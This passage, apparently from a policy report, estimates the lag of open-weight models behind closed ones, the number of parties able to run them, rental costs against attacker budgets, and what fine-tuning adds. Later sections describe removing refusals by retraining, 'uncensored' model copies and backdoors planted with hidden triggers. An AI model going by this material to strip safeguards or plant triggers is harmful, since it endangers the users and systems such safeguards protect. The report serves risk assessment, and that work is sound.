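| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| CAISI | General, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
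| Epoch AI | Photographs of furniture, September 2026 | Best available | 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on similar material, on purpose or by accident. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included some private ones, found it level with models eight months old. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

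| Benchmark (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions, public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. Every model in the table answers more than 90% of GPQA questions correctly, so the test can't show much of a gap between them. PortBench is both private and hard. An open-weight model might do badly on it because its developer never saw anything like it, or simply because a harder test leaves more room for the better model to score higher. In either case, averages made up largely of old public tests will tend to understate the lag.

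Unreleased models also make the measured lag shorter than the true one. Every measurement above compares published open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could use or test, but a laboratory's best system may not be available to outsiders. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public got Claude Fable 5. If closed developers' best models are generally about four months ahead of the ones they sell, the lag behind the true frontier could be twice what Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro. Open-weight developers also hold models back for testing, though perhaps for less time, so unreleased models probably add less than the full four months to the lag.

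Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model and partly to benchmarks being imperfect measures of performance on real tasks.

Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Testers often use these models through a hosting company, whose faulty software or over-compressed copy of the model can lower the scores. Closed models usually avoid this problem because they come straight from the developer. AISI didn't use the publishers' own services for the open-weight models it tested or make a special effort to get the best out of them, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. But poor hosting can't explain the longest lags in the table, because CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers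 it had set up and checked itself.

The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are for misuse. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer layer of filters switched off to measure the most they could do, but the public gets them with the filters on. Someone who wants help with an attack may therefore get much less from a closed model than its score suggests, and an open-weight model several months older could already be more useful to them.

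The gap is small for ordinary requests. On the website Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and the site turns the votes into ratings. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points in the week of 16 November, and that the top Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. As IT之家 cautioned, the ranking measures taste more than skill, and most prompts are probably too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

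CAISI's general results of six and eight months probably deserve the most weight, because CAISI ran the models itself, included private tests and, in at least the V4 Pro case, fixed its list of benchmarks beforehand. But its newest result is from July, before K3.1 Pro came out. In late 2026, open-weight models were probably three to eight months behind the best public closed models, with the longer figures more likely for hard tasks that take many steps.

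### Chips and distillation

Two developments in November 2026 made a longer lag more likely. The first was a US rule on rented computing power. Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China, so Chinese developers have rented such chips in other countries. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November also requires licences for these rentals above a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. By Epoch AI's estimates, even the smallest of the five largest laboratories had about 800 times the threshold amount of computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that stays under the threshold can run and adjust models, but it will struggle to pretrain one near the frontier.

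The other was a campaign by closed developers against distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs. The weaker model learns from finished solutions that it would otherwise have to find by expensive trial and error, which helps explain why followers can stay close with much less computing power. But followers can't start until the stronger model is available to customers, so distillation alone can shorten the lag but not remove it. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to detect and block distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* adds that closed developers obscure their models' step-by-step reasoning, the part of the answer most useful for training.

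People familiar with two Chinese developers told Reuters that these measures were already causing delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but better defences against distillation delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it lost all of that, it would expect to take a year or longer between major releases instead of six months, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. One source also said that Moonshot had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Moonshot has denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has a reason to look for computing power elsewhere and was already doing so in Europe.

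Longer gaps between open-weight releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose an open-weight model is three months behind at release and closed models improve steadily. If the next one arrives six months later, the lag grows from three months to nine before it drops back, and averages six. If it arrives a year later, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. In practice, several publishers release models in turn. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro came out within about 14 weeks of one another, so the average lag would rise this much only if all the leading publishers slowed down together.

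Tom's Hardware also suggested that Chinese models may be nine months behind, up from the three to six months that Mozilla had estimated in September. It cited Artificial Analysis's main index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap looks much smaller, 368 to 337, on the company's other index, which Raschka used because it keeps a common scale over time. The main index had recently changed, and Chinese models do worse on some of the tests it added, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Part of the gap on the main index therefore comes from the new tests, though these may be measuring a weakness that was there all along.

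There are also reasons to expect limited damage. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size, though nobody outside the company could check the weights in November. The US rule also doesn't stop American companies from publishing weights. Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the frontier. If every Chinese publisher stopped, the lag would start at about six months, provided that Amazon or someone else kept releasing models.

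### What a lag of N months does to the number of holders

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. For the next 131 days, as far as anyone knows, only closed developers and their cloud partners had models that did as well as these two on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. On 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that matched them on those tasks and could be run by anyone with suitable servers.

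To see what the length of that wait changes, take a fixed level of skill that five closed laboratories reach at month 0. After N months a publisher releases an open-weight model that matches it. Suppose that 1,000 parties can run the model straight away and that another 100 join them each month. These two numbers are made up for the example. At month t the number of parties with the skill is

H(t) = 5, if t is less than N

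H(t) = 5 + 1,000 + 100(t − N), from month N onwards

| Months since the closed laboratories reached the level | Parties, with a lag of 4 months | Parties, with a lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,205 | 5 |
| 12 | 1,805 | 1,305 |
| 24 | 3,005 | 2,505 |

At six months, a government would have to deal with over a thousand parties under the shorter lag, but only five under the longer one. At two years, the longer lag reduces the count by only a sixth. On these assumptions, chip rules and defences against distillation can delay the spread of each new level of capability, but they do little to reduce the number of parties that eventually have it, unless publishers stop releasing weights altogether and the lag, N, never ends.

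The real curve would probably steepen again later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, so a given level of capability would reach people with servers first and people with good home computers some months later.

If frontier-level capability means being no more than six months behind the best closed model, all holders of the newest open-weight model have it when the lag is four months, and none of them do when it is nine. This threshold is especially awkward now because the measured lag is close to six months. Open-weight models were within the threshold on Epoch AI's general average in early 2026, but GLM-5.3 was at or just beyond it on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

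The first premise therefore holds if "near" means within about eight months, but not if it means level with the best. The argument about correction usually needs only the looser sense. Judging by the record so far, if a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model in January, a downloadable model will have it before the end of the year, and by then the five laboratories will have stronger models.

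## Who can run a downloaded model, and how many do

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but it is far too big to run on a home computer. The second premise of the argument is that many parties besides the publishers can run models like it on hardware they own or rent. The main obstacle is memory, and renting hardware with enough of it costs a few hundred dollars a day. It is much harder to find out how many parties run these models.

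### How much memory a model takes up

A chip can only answer quickly if the model's weights are in its fast memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the arithmetic is short:

Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 byte = 1.4 TB

A model with 750 billion weights: 750 billion × 0.5 byte = 375 GB

According to it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI*, the top Chinese models of 2026 have between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, so these two examples are roughly at the ends of that range.

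K3's actual file is 1.56 TB, because some of the weights stay at two bytes each and the 4-bit ones need extra scaling factors. Running the model also takes working memory for the conversation so far. The chipmaker AMD (2026) estimated this at about 124 GB for a single conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts. On the day Moonshot published the weights, AMD posted instructions for running K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights and one such conversation would fill about 221 GB of each chip's 309 GB of memory. AMD tested the set-up on 1,319 school maths problems but made no claims about its speed.

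| Hardware | Memory | 750 billion weights (375 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | No, the weights alone need 12 cards | No, the weights alone need 49 cards |
| Eight Nvidia H100 chips | 640 GB | Yes | No, the weights alone need 20 chips |
| Eight chips with 192 GB each | 1,536 GB | Yes | No, just too small |
| Eight AMD MI355X chips | 2,474 GB | Yes | Yes |

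AMD's test shows that one server can run K3 if its chips have enough memory, but eight 192 GB chips are not enough. Some companies that sell computing power say that K3 needs more than one server. Yotta Labs (2026), for example, wrote that it can't realistically run on eight chips and needs at least several linked servers.

K3 can also run from ordinary computer memory, which is slower, because it uses only a small part of itself at a time. Its weights are mostly divided into 896 groups called experts in each of nearly all its layers, and the model picks 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion weights are therefore active per token, or 52 GB. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. The total number of weights determines how much memory K3 needs, and the active number largely determines how fast it can run:

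tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ active weights = 576 GB/s ÷ 52 GB ≈ 11

Featherless, which sells hosted access to K3, made this calculation for a server with fast ordinary memory and expects the real speed to be well below 11 tokens per second. It considers that good enough for jobs left to run overnight but not for an AI agent, which may have to write thousands of tokens between actions. By the same formula, eight MI355X chips, which each read memory at 8 TB/s, have a theoretical maximum above 1,200 tokens per second, though they wouldn't reach it in practice either.

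### Renting, buying and running one copy

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the price of one H100 at roughly $40,000. K3 would need 20 of them just to hold its weights, and in practice three servers of eight chips each. Renting is far cheaper for short periods. Thunder Compute advertises A100 and H100 machines from $1.09 an hour, presumably for one chip of the cheaper kind. Because this is one vendor's lowest price, the table also uses an assumed $3 an hour per chip.

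| Model | Chips | To buy the chips | To rent them for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion weights | 8 H100s | $320,000 | $209 to $576 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 H100s | $960,000 | $628 to $1,728 |

The purchase prices leave out the servers that hold the chips, the electricity and the staff. The H100 is not ideal for K3. According to Thunder Compute, the H100 can load the 4-bit weights but has to convert them as it runs, while newer chips compute with them directly.

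Most people who want K3's answers have little financial reason to run the model themselves. Hosted access costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Renting 24 chips for a day costs $628 at the lowest price, which would buy about 42 million output tokens from a host. To match that, a renter would have to produce about 485 tokens per second all day, or over 1,300 at $3 per chip-hour. (Counting input tokens would lower these thresholds.) Firms with heavy, steady use can reach them. Others would rent because they have data they can't send to another company, want to change the model, or don't want a host to see what they ask. Someone planning a crime may well have the last reason, and a few hundred dollars a day is unlikely to deter them.

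Setting up the software takes some skill, but less than it used to. K3 has an unusual design that older serving programs couldn't handle. *Kimi K3* (Bunea, 2026) reported that Moonshot released support for the model in vLLM, a widely used serving program, together with the weights. AMD's instructions amount to downloading a prepared software package, setting some options and starting a server.

One running copy gives its holder the model's skills, but far less capacity than a laboratory has. AMD's example configuration handles up to 64 requests at a time, each limited to about 16,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used all of it for a K3-sized model, at 24 chips per copy, it could run 72,500 copies at once. It also has to train new models and serve its customers, but even a hundredth of that computing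 power would run 725 copies.

How much this matters depends on the task, and some dangerous tasks need little computing. According to a report on Epoch AI's list of its open-model research, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. At K3's hosted price, $1,000 buys about 67 million output tokens. A rented server could generate that many in a day or two at a sustained 500 tokens per second. A server running K3 from ordinary memory would need at least 70 days, by which time Firefox would probably have installed the fix on most computers.

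On other tasks, results keep improving as spending rises. Zhang cites AISI research in which models given larger token budgets succeeded more often at cyber tasks, and warns that testers with small budgets have underestimated what an attacker with AI could do. A holder with one server can make a few long attempts at a hard problem, while a laboratory can make thousands in parallel and keep the best. On such tasks, a model's benchmark score overstates what a holder with little computing power can achieve with it.

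Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. If that continues, chip rents may rise, which would probably affect small holders before large ones with long contracts.

### Home computers

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090 (then under $2,500), could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, which is small enough for such a card, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released just under eight months earlier. Epoch AI added that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

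As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its open-model research included no newer study of consumer hardware. If the 2025 relationship still held, a gaming card in December 2026 could run a model that matched the frontier as it stood at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. June seems too recent, because the best open-weight models of any size are three to eight months behind the frontier, and a model that fits on a gaming card can be at most one-fortieth the size of K3.

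Small models have kept improving. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reported in May that the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 takes up about 20 GB at 4 bits per weight and generates more than 30 tokens per second on a 24 GB card. A much smaller version fits into about 1.5 GB and can run on a phone. Meanwhile, the publishers' largest models have become harder to run at home. In 2025 a single card could hold Qwen3 30B, but holding K3 would take 49 of the same card.

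### What different budgets buy

Tse and colleagues sort actors into four tiers and expect mainly the top tier, well-resourced actors, to misuse the largest models, but they give no dollar amounts for any tier. Zhang gives dollar amounts in a scheme for describing possible attackers before a model's release. The scheme has six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang based the money tiers on what terrorists and criminals have spent, adjusted to 2026 dollars.

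| Budget | Zhang's example | What it buys of a K3-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 2010 stabbing of a British MP (at most about $75) | 14 to 38 hours of rental |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | 2006 attempt to bomb German trains | Up to 4 to 11 weeks of rental |
| $50,000 to $1 million | 11 September attacks (about $900,000) | Chips for one copy, at the top of the range |
| $1 million to $10 million | Conti group's ransomware campaigns | Chips for one to ten copies |
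| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Chips for more than ten copies |

The last column uses the rental and purchase prices above. Zhang draws on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe from 1994 to 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Few of those plotters could have bought the hardware for K3, but most could probably have rented it for a day.

Money is therefore a weaker barrier than Tse and colleagues suggest, at least for someone who wants to run the model briefly without changing it. Skill may stop more people. Zhang defines five skill levels. A "basic" actor only types prompts into an existing service, while an "intermediate" one can set up and run a model without outside help. An "advanced" actor builds automated systems around the model, an "expert" alters the weights, and a "pioneer" invents new methods. Running K3 on rented chips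 takes intermediate skill, but running a small model at home takes hardly any, because existing programs do the set-up.

One of Zhang's worked examples is a criminal group of five people with advanced AI skills, rented infrastructure and a budget of $50,000 to $1 million. At the low end of that budget, they could run K3 around the clock for at least four weeks. On these assumptions, they would have a near-frontier model despite having few resources compared with a model developer. The group knows only the basics about the systems it wants to attack, and Zhang suggests that it would benefit most from a model that supplies the knowledge it lacks.

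The company that owns the chips also has a record of each rental, and whoever sells a buyer 24 H100s has a record of the sale. Neither necessarily knows which model the customer runs.

### What people have counted

Hugging Face download counts are by far the most quoted measure of how widely open weights have spread. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 of the main open language models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, including 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models.

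In these counts, a download is any request to the site for a model's files, including requests from programs. A company's automated tests may fetch the same model every time someone changes a line of code, and a server may fetch it again whenever it restarts. Lambert and Brand point out that such requests inflate the totals, especially for small models, and they removed suspicious spikes from their older data.

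About 75% of the tracked downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B, with about 2 billion weights, had 207 million downloads by late May, more than any other tracked model. Downloads across Hugging Face as a whole tilt even more towards small models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on one day in July 2026. The leader, with 255 million downloads, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that can't hold a conversation or attack a network. It converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare them.

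The downloads of very large models are more relevant. For models with more than 250 billion weights, Lambert and Brand's lists show these totals on 23 May 2026:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7 million |
| GLM-5 (a compressed version) | 7.9 million |

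Download counts can't be the number of parties running the models. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up at least 500 GB, which requires seven H100s. Running a separate copy for each of its 11.7 million downloads would have required over 80 million H100s. Epoch AI's reference figure for the whole world is equivalent to 16 million H100s.

Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a hundred of its servers adds only one download to the count. Cloud companies often keep their own copies and provide those to customers, and many Chinese users download from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, with repeats removed. These are more precise than the public counts, but they can't show what happens to a file after the download.

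Published download totals for Alibaba's Qwen models differ too much in scope to compare, and most of the downloads they count are of small models. Fortune (2026), citing a statement by Alibaba, reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms, and gives 2.045 billion for Hugging Face alone in 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Qwen language models on Hugging Face from late 2023 to March 2026. Their count covers fewer kinds of model and stops earlier, which explains at least part of the difference.

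#### Modified models

Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its 460-odd Qwen models. A derivative is a changed version that someone has posted, so each one comes from a person or organisation that has worked with the weights. But one enthusiast can post dozens, and a repackaged file may differ from the original only in its format. Lambert and Brand exclude such repackaged files and any derivative with five or fewer downloads, and still found a burst of spam in June 2024.

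Many posted models get hardly any use. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. theCUBE Research later put the share of models below 200 downloads at 85.6%. By either figure, a count of derivatives greatly overstates the number of models people rely on. But it also leaves out private models, because companies rarely post the versions they adapt for themselves. It would miss a firm like Revolut if the firm fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on its own servers and did not publish the result.

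#### Hosted and business use

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many hosts and publishes how many tokens each model handles. In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026 it handled 69 trillion tokens, 34.25 trillion of them for Chinese models, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. These figures cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, though the article treats them as global AI usage. They exclude usage that companies buy directly from a developer or host, and usage of models that people run privately.

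Tokens are better evidence of use than downloads, and the two can differ sharply for individual models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release in December 2025, with no comparable rise in downloads. DeepSeek had 31.1% that January, although Qwen had many times more downloads. Lambert and Brand say that their usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That seems right for the shift from American to Chinese models, but downloads don't work for estimating how many people use a particular large model.

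R1 and DeepSeek-V3 together handled as much as 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, and some of the customers paying for those tokens must have found them valuable. Cloutier and colleagues were therefore exaggerating when they wrote that after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". If they had been right, downloads would be nearly worthless as evidence of use, because R1 has more downloads than any other very large model. The OpenRouter customers were using hosts, however, so a model can be heavily used even if few actors hold a copy.

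In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that American companies had begun to look to Chinese models as these closed the gap. Companies probably add holders faster than hobbyists do, since they can afford the servers. Yotta Labs recommends that most teams send their hardest questions to a hosted K3 and run smaller models themselves. If companies follow that advice, a survey of how many "use Chinese open models" will count many that hold no model near the frontier. Public demos are even weaker evidence. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), a study of Hugging Face, noted that a model can have many downloads without appearing in any public application.

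Another way to look for holders is to scan the internet for servers that answer in the format of common model-serving programs, but a scan is a poor guide to how many parties hold a near-frontier model. It finds private servers whose owners have left them open to the internet and misses any behind a firewall, where a bank or a careful criminal would put one. Most of the exposed machines probably run small models, because the easiest programs to set up are the ones for home computers. A server that changes its address can also be counted more than once.

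### How many holders there are

Nobody has counted the holders of near-frontier models, so any estimate rests on assumptions. This one starts with Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and was close to the frontier of open-weight models that spring. It had 11.7 million downloads in about four months.

The most important unknown is how many downloads a typical party makes. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counts 4.3 million downloads in 30 days and 11,200 likes for fifteen notable models released in June and July 2026. That is nearly 400 downloads per like, and an account can like a model only once. Many holders never like a model, and many people who do never download it, so this is only a hint that the number of downloads per party is in the hundreds or higher. The table uses 400 downloads per party for the high estimate and 10,000 for the low one.

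| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Kimi K2.5 | 11.7 million | 11.7 million |
| Downloads per party | 10,000 | 400 |
| Parties that downloaded it | 1,170 | 29,250 |
| Share with the means to run it | 25% | 50% |
| Holders of K2.5 through Hugging Face | about 290 | about 14,600 |
| Multiplier for other models and other sources | 1.5 | 3 |
| Holders of a near-frontier model | about 440 | about 44,000 |

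The share of downloaders able to run the model and the multiplier are both guesses. The share excludes people who downloaded only some of the files or who lack a suitable server. The multiplier adds holders who chose another model of similar strength, or who got the weights from ModelScope, a cloud company or a colleague.

The low figure is probably too low. Many of the 270 organisations in Interconnects' index could run a model as large as K2.5, and adding the hosts, cloud companies, large firms, universities, security companies and government laboratories that have the servers should easily bring the number past 1,000. At the high end, 44,000 holders with eight H100s each would need about 350,000 chips, roughly 2% of the world's total. That is possible, but it is a large share when hosts and laboratories are competing for the same chips.

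A near-frontier model of K2.5's size therefore plausibly has 1,000 to 40,000 holders, with several thousand more likely than either extreme. K3 probably has fewer because it needs three times as many H100s, although some holders of smaller models will have moved up to it. The figure for late 2026 could be higher than the spring data imply, because business interest has grown since then. Either end of the range could plausibly be off by a factor of three.

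The effective number would be far lower, because hosts and large companies probably run most copies.

Many more parties could become holders quickly. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025. If 1% of them have the skill to run a model on rented chips and can spend $1,000, 130,000 people could have K3 running within a day or two. Because the delay is so short, a government trying to stop a particular misuse would have to consider these people as well as current holders.

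People who run small models at home belong in a separate count. There may be millions of them, since a phone can run the smallest Gemma 4 and a gaming PC can run the 31-billion-weight version. Adding them to the holders of K3 or GLM-5.3 would make the number of actors near the frontier look a thousand times larger than it is. But the two groups remain separate only if the capability threshold for being counted rises with the frontier. If the threshold is fixed at what the best closed model could do in August 2025, and Epoch AI's one-year rule has held, home users began to reach it around August 2026. The count would then have grown from thousands to perhaps millions without any new actor getting close to the current frontier.

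## What fine-tuning and further training add

The third premise is that holders can change the models they run, for far less than pretraining costs. That covers three quite different powers. A holder might change how the model behaves, for instance by removing its refusals. It might make the model better at one kind of work, such as programming or finding security flaws. Or it might turn the model into something better than any laboratory has. All three use further training, but what they take differs enormously:

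| Power | Data | Computing power | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | A small set of examples | From one rented chip for a small model to several servers for a very large one | Ordinary fine-tuning skills, or none if someone has already posted the altered model |
| Adding skill in one field | Many practice tasks that a program can score reliably | From about a million dollars' worth of rented chips to more than the original model took | A team experienced in reinforcement learning |
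| Advancing the frontier | Trillions of tokens of text, plus practice tasks in many fields | That of a leading laboratory | That of a leading laboratory |

Retraining all the weights of a very large model takes much more hardware than running it. During training, the chips usually hold at least two bytes for each weight, as much again for its latest correction, and as much again for each of two running averages that help set the size of the next step:

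750 billion weights × 4 numbers × 2 bytes = 6 TB

Training all the weights takes 16 times the memory that the 4-bit model needs to run, enough to fill 75 H100s before counting the text being processed. At $3 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $5,400 a day. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which is often enough to change a model's behaviour.

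### Changing behaviour

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests such as GPQA.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to train anything. Wallace and colleagues point out that others had already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models. The search company Perplexity, for example, posted one of DeepSeek-R1. So the number of people who have a model without safeguards can exceed the number able to remove safeguards themselves.

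Holders can also lose safeguards by accident. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned companies that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Someone who downloads a modified copy may not know how it was changed. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which then leaked a project's passwords and keys whenever its input contained a certain trigger. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

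Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive retraining, but as of late 2026 retraining still seems able to remove the safeguards on models near the frontier. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that future releases would probably need more durable safeguards, among other things. In 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA still told companies that anyone holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

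One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. Someone with the weights would then have to teach the model that knowledge, which is harder than training it to stop withholding what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argued in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this makes open-weight models more resistant to tampering. But OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The datasets were very large, so the remaining half may have been enough.

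### OpenAI's worst case

Removing refusals gives a holder of the weights access to everything the model already knows. Wallace and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could add with further training. Their hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but lacked the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million rents about 460 H100s for a month. OpenAI researchers played the attacker, using the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods.

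For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked, using public question sets, internal specialist data and laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes to find. It compared the result with a version of its closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. On four more tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

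Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. On a set of long-form questions about making biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it wouldn't answer. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Cyber training achieved much less. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges it hadn't trained on rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints. Other methods, such as letting the model choose among several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional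 set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level in biology or cyber, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

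OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. But few real attackers have OpenAI's methods, so the test was demanding in that respect. It was weaker in other ways. The cyber training set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers used fairly simple tools around the model. They also didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, which they acknowledge makes the rivals look weaker than they could be.

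The study is very weak evidence about later models, because what training adds depends on the model it starts from. Most of gpt-oss's failures on the cyber tasks came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Training on more hacking puzzles did little to fix these problems, but a model that is already good at long tasks might gain a lot from the same training. By April 2026 open-weight models had passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so an attacker today would start with a much better agent than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach High.

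### How Z.ai made GLM-5.3

A year after OpenAI's study, a publisher showed what much heavier post-training could do. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. These are some of its results, with those of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
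|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known bugs (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench: exploiting bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine (score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering (%) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

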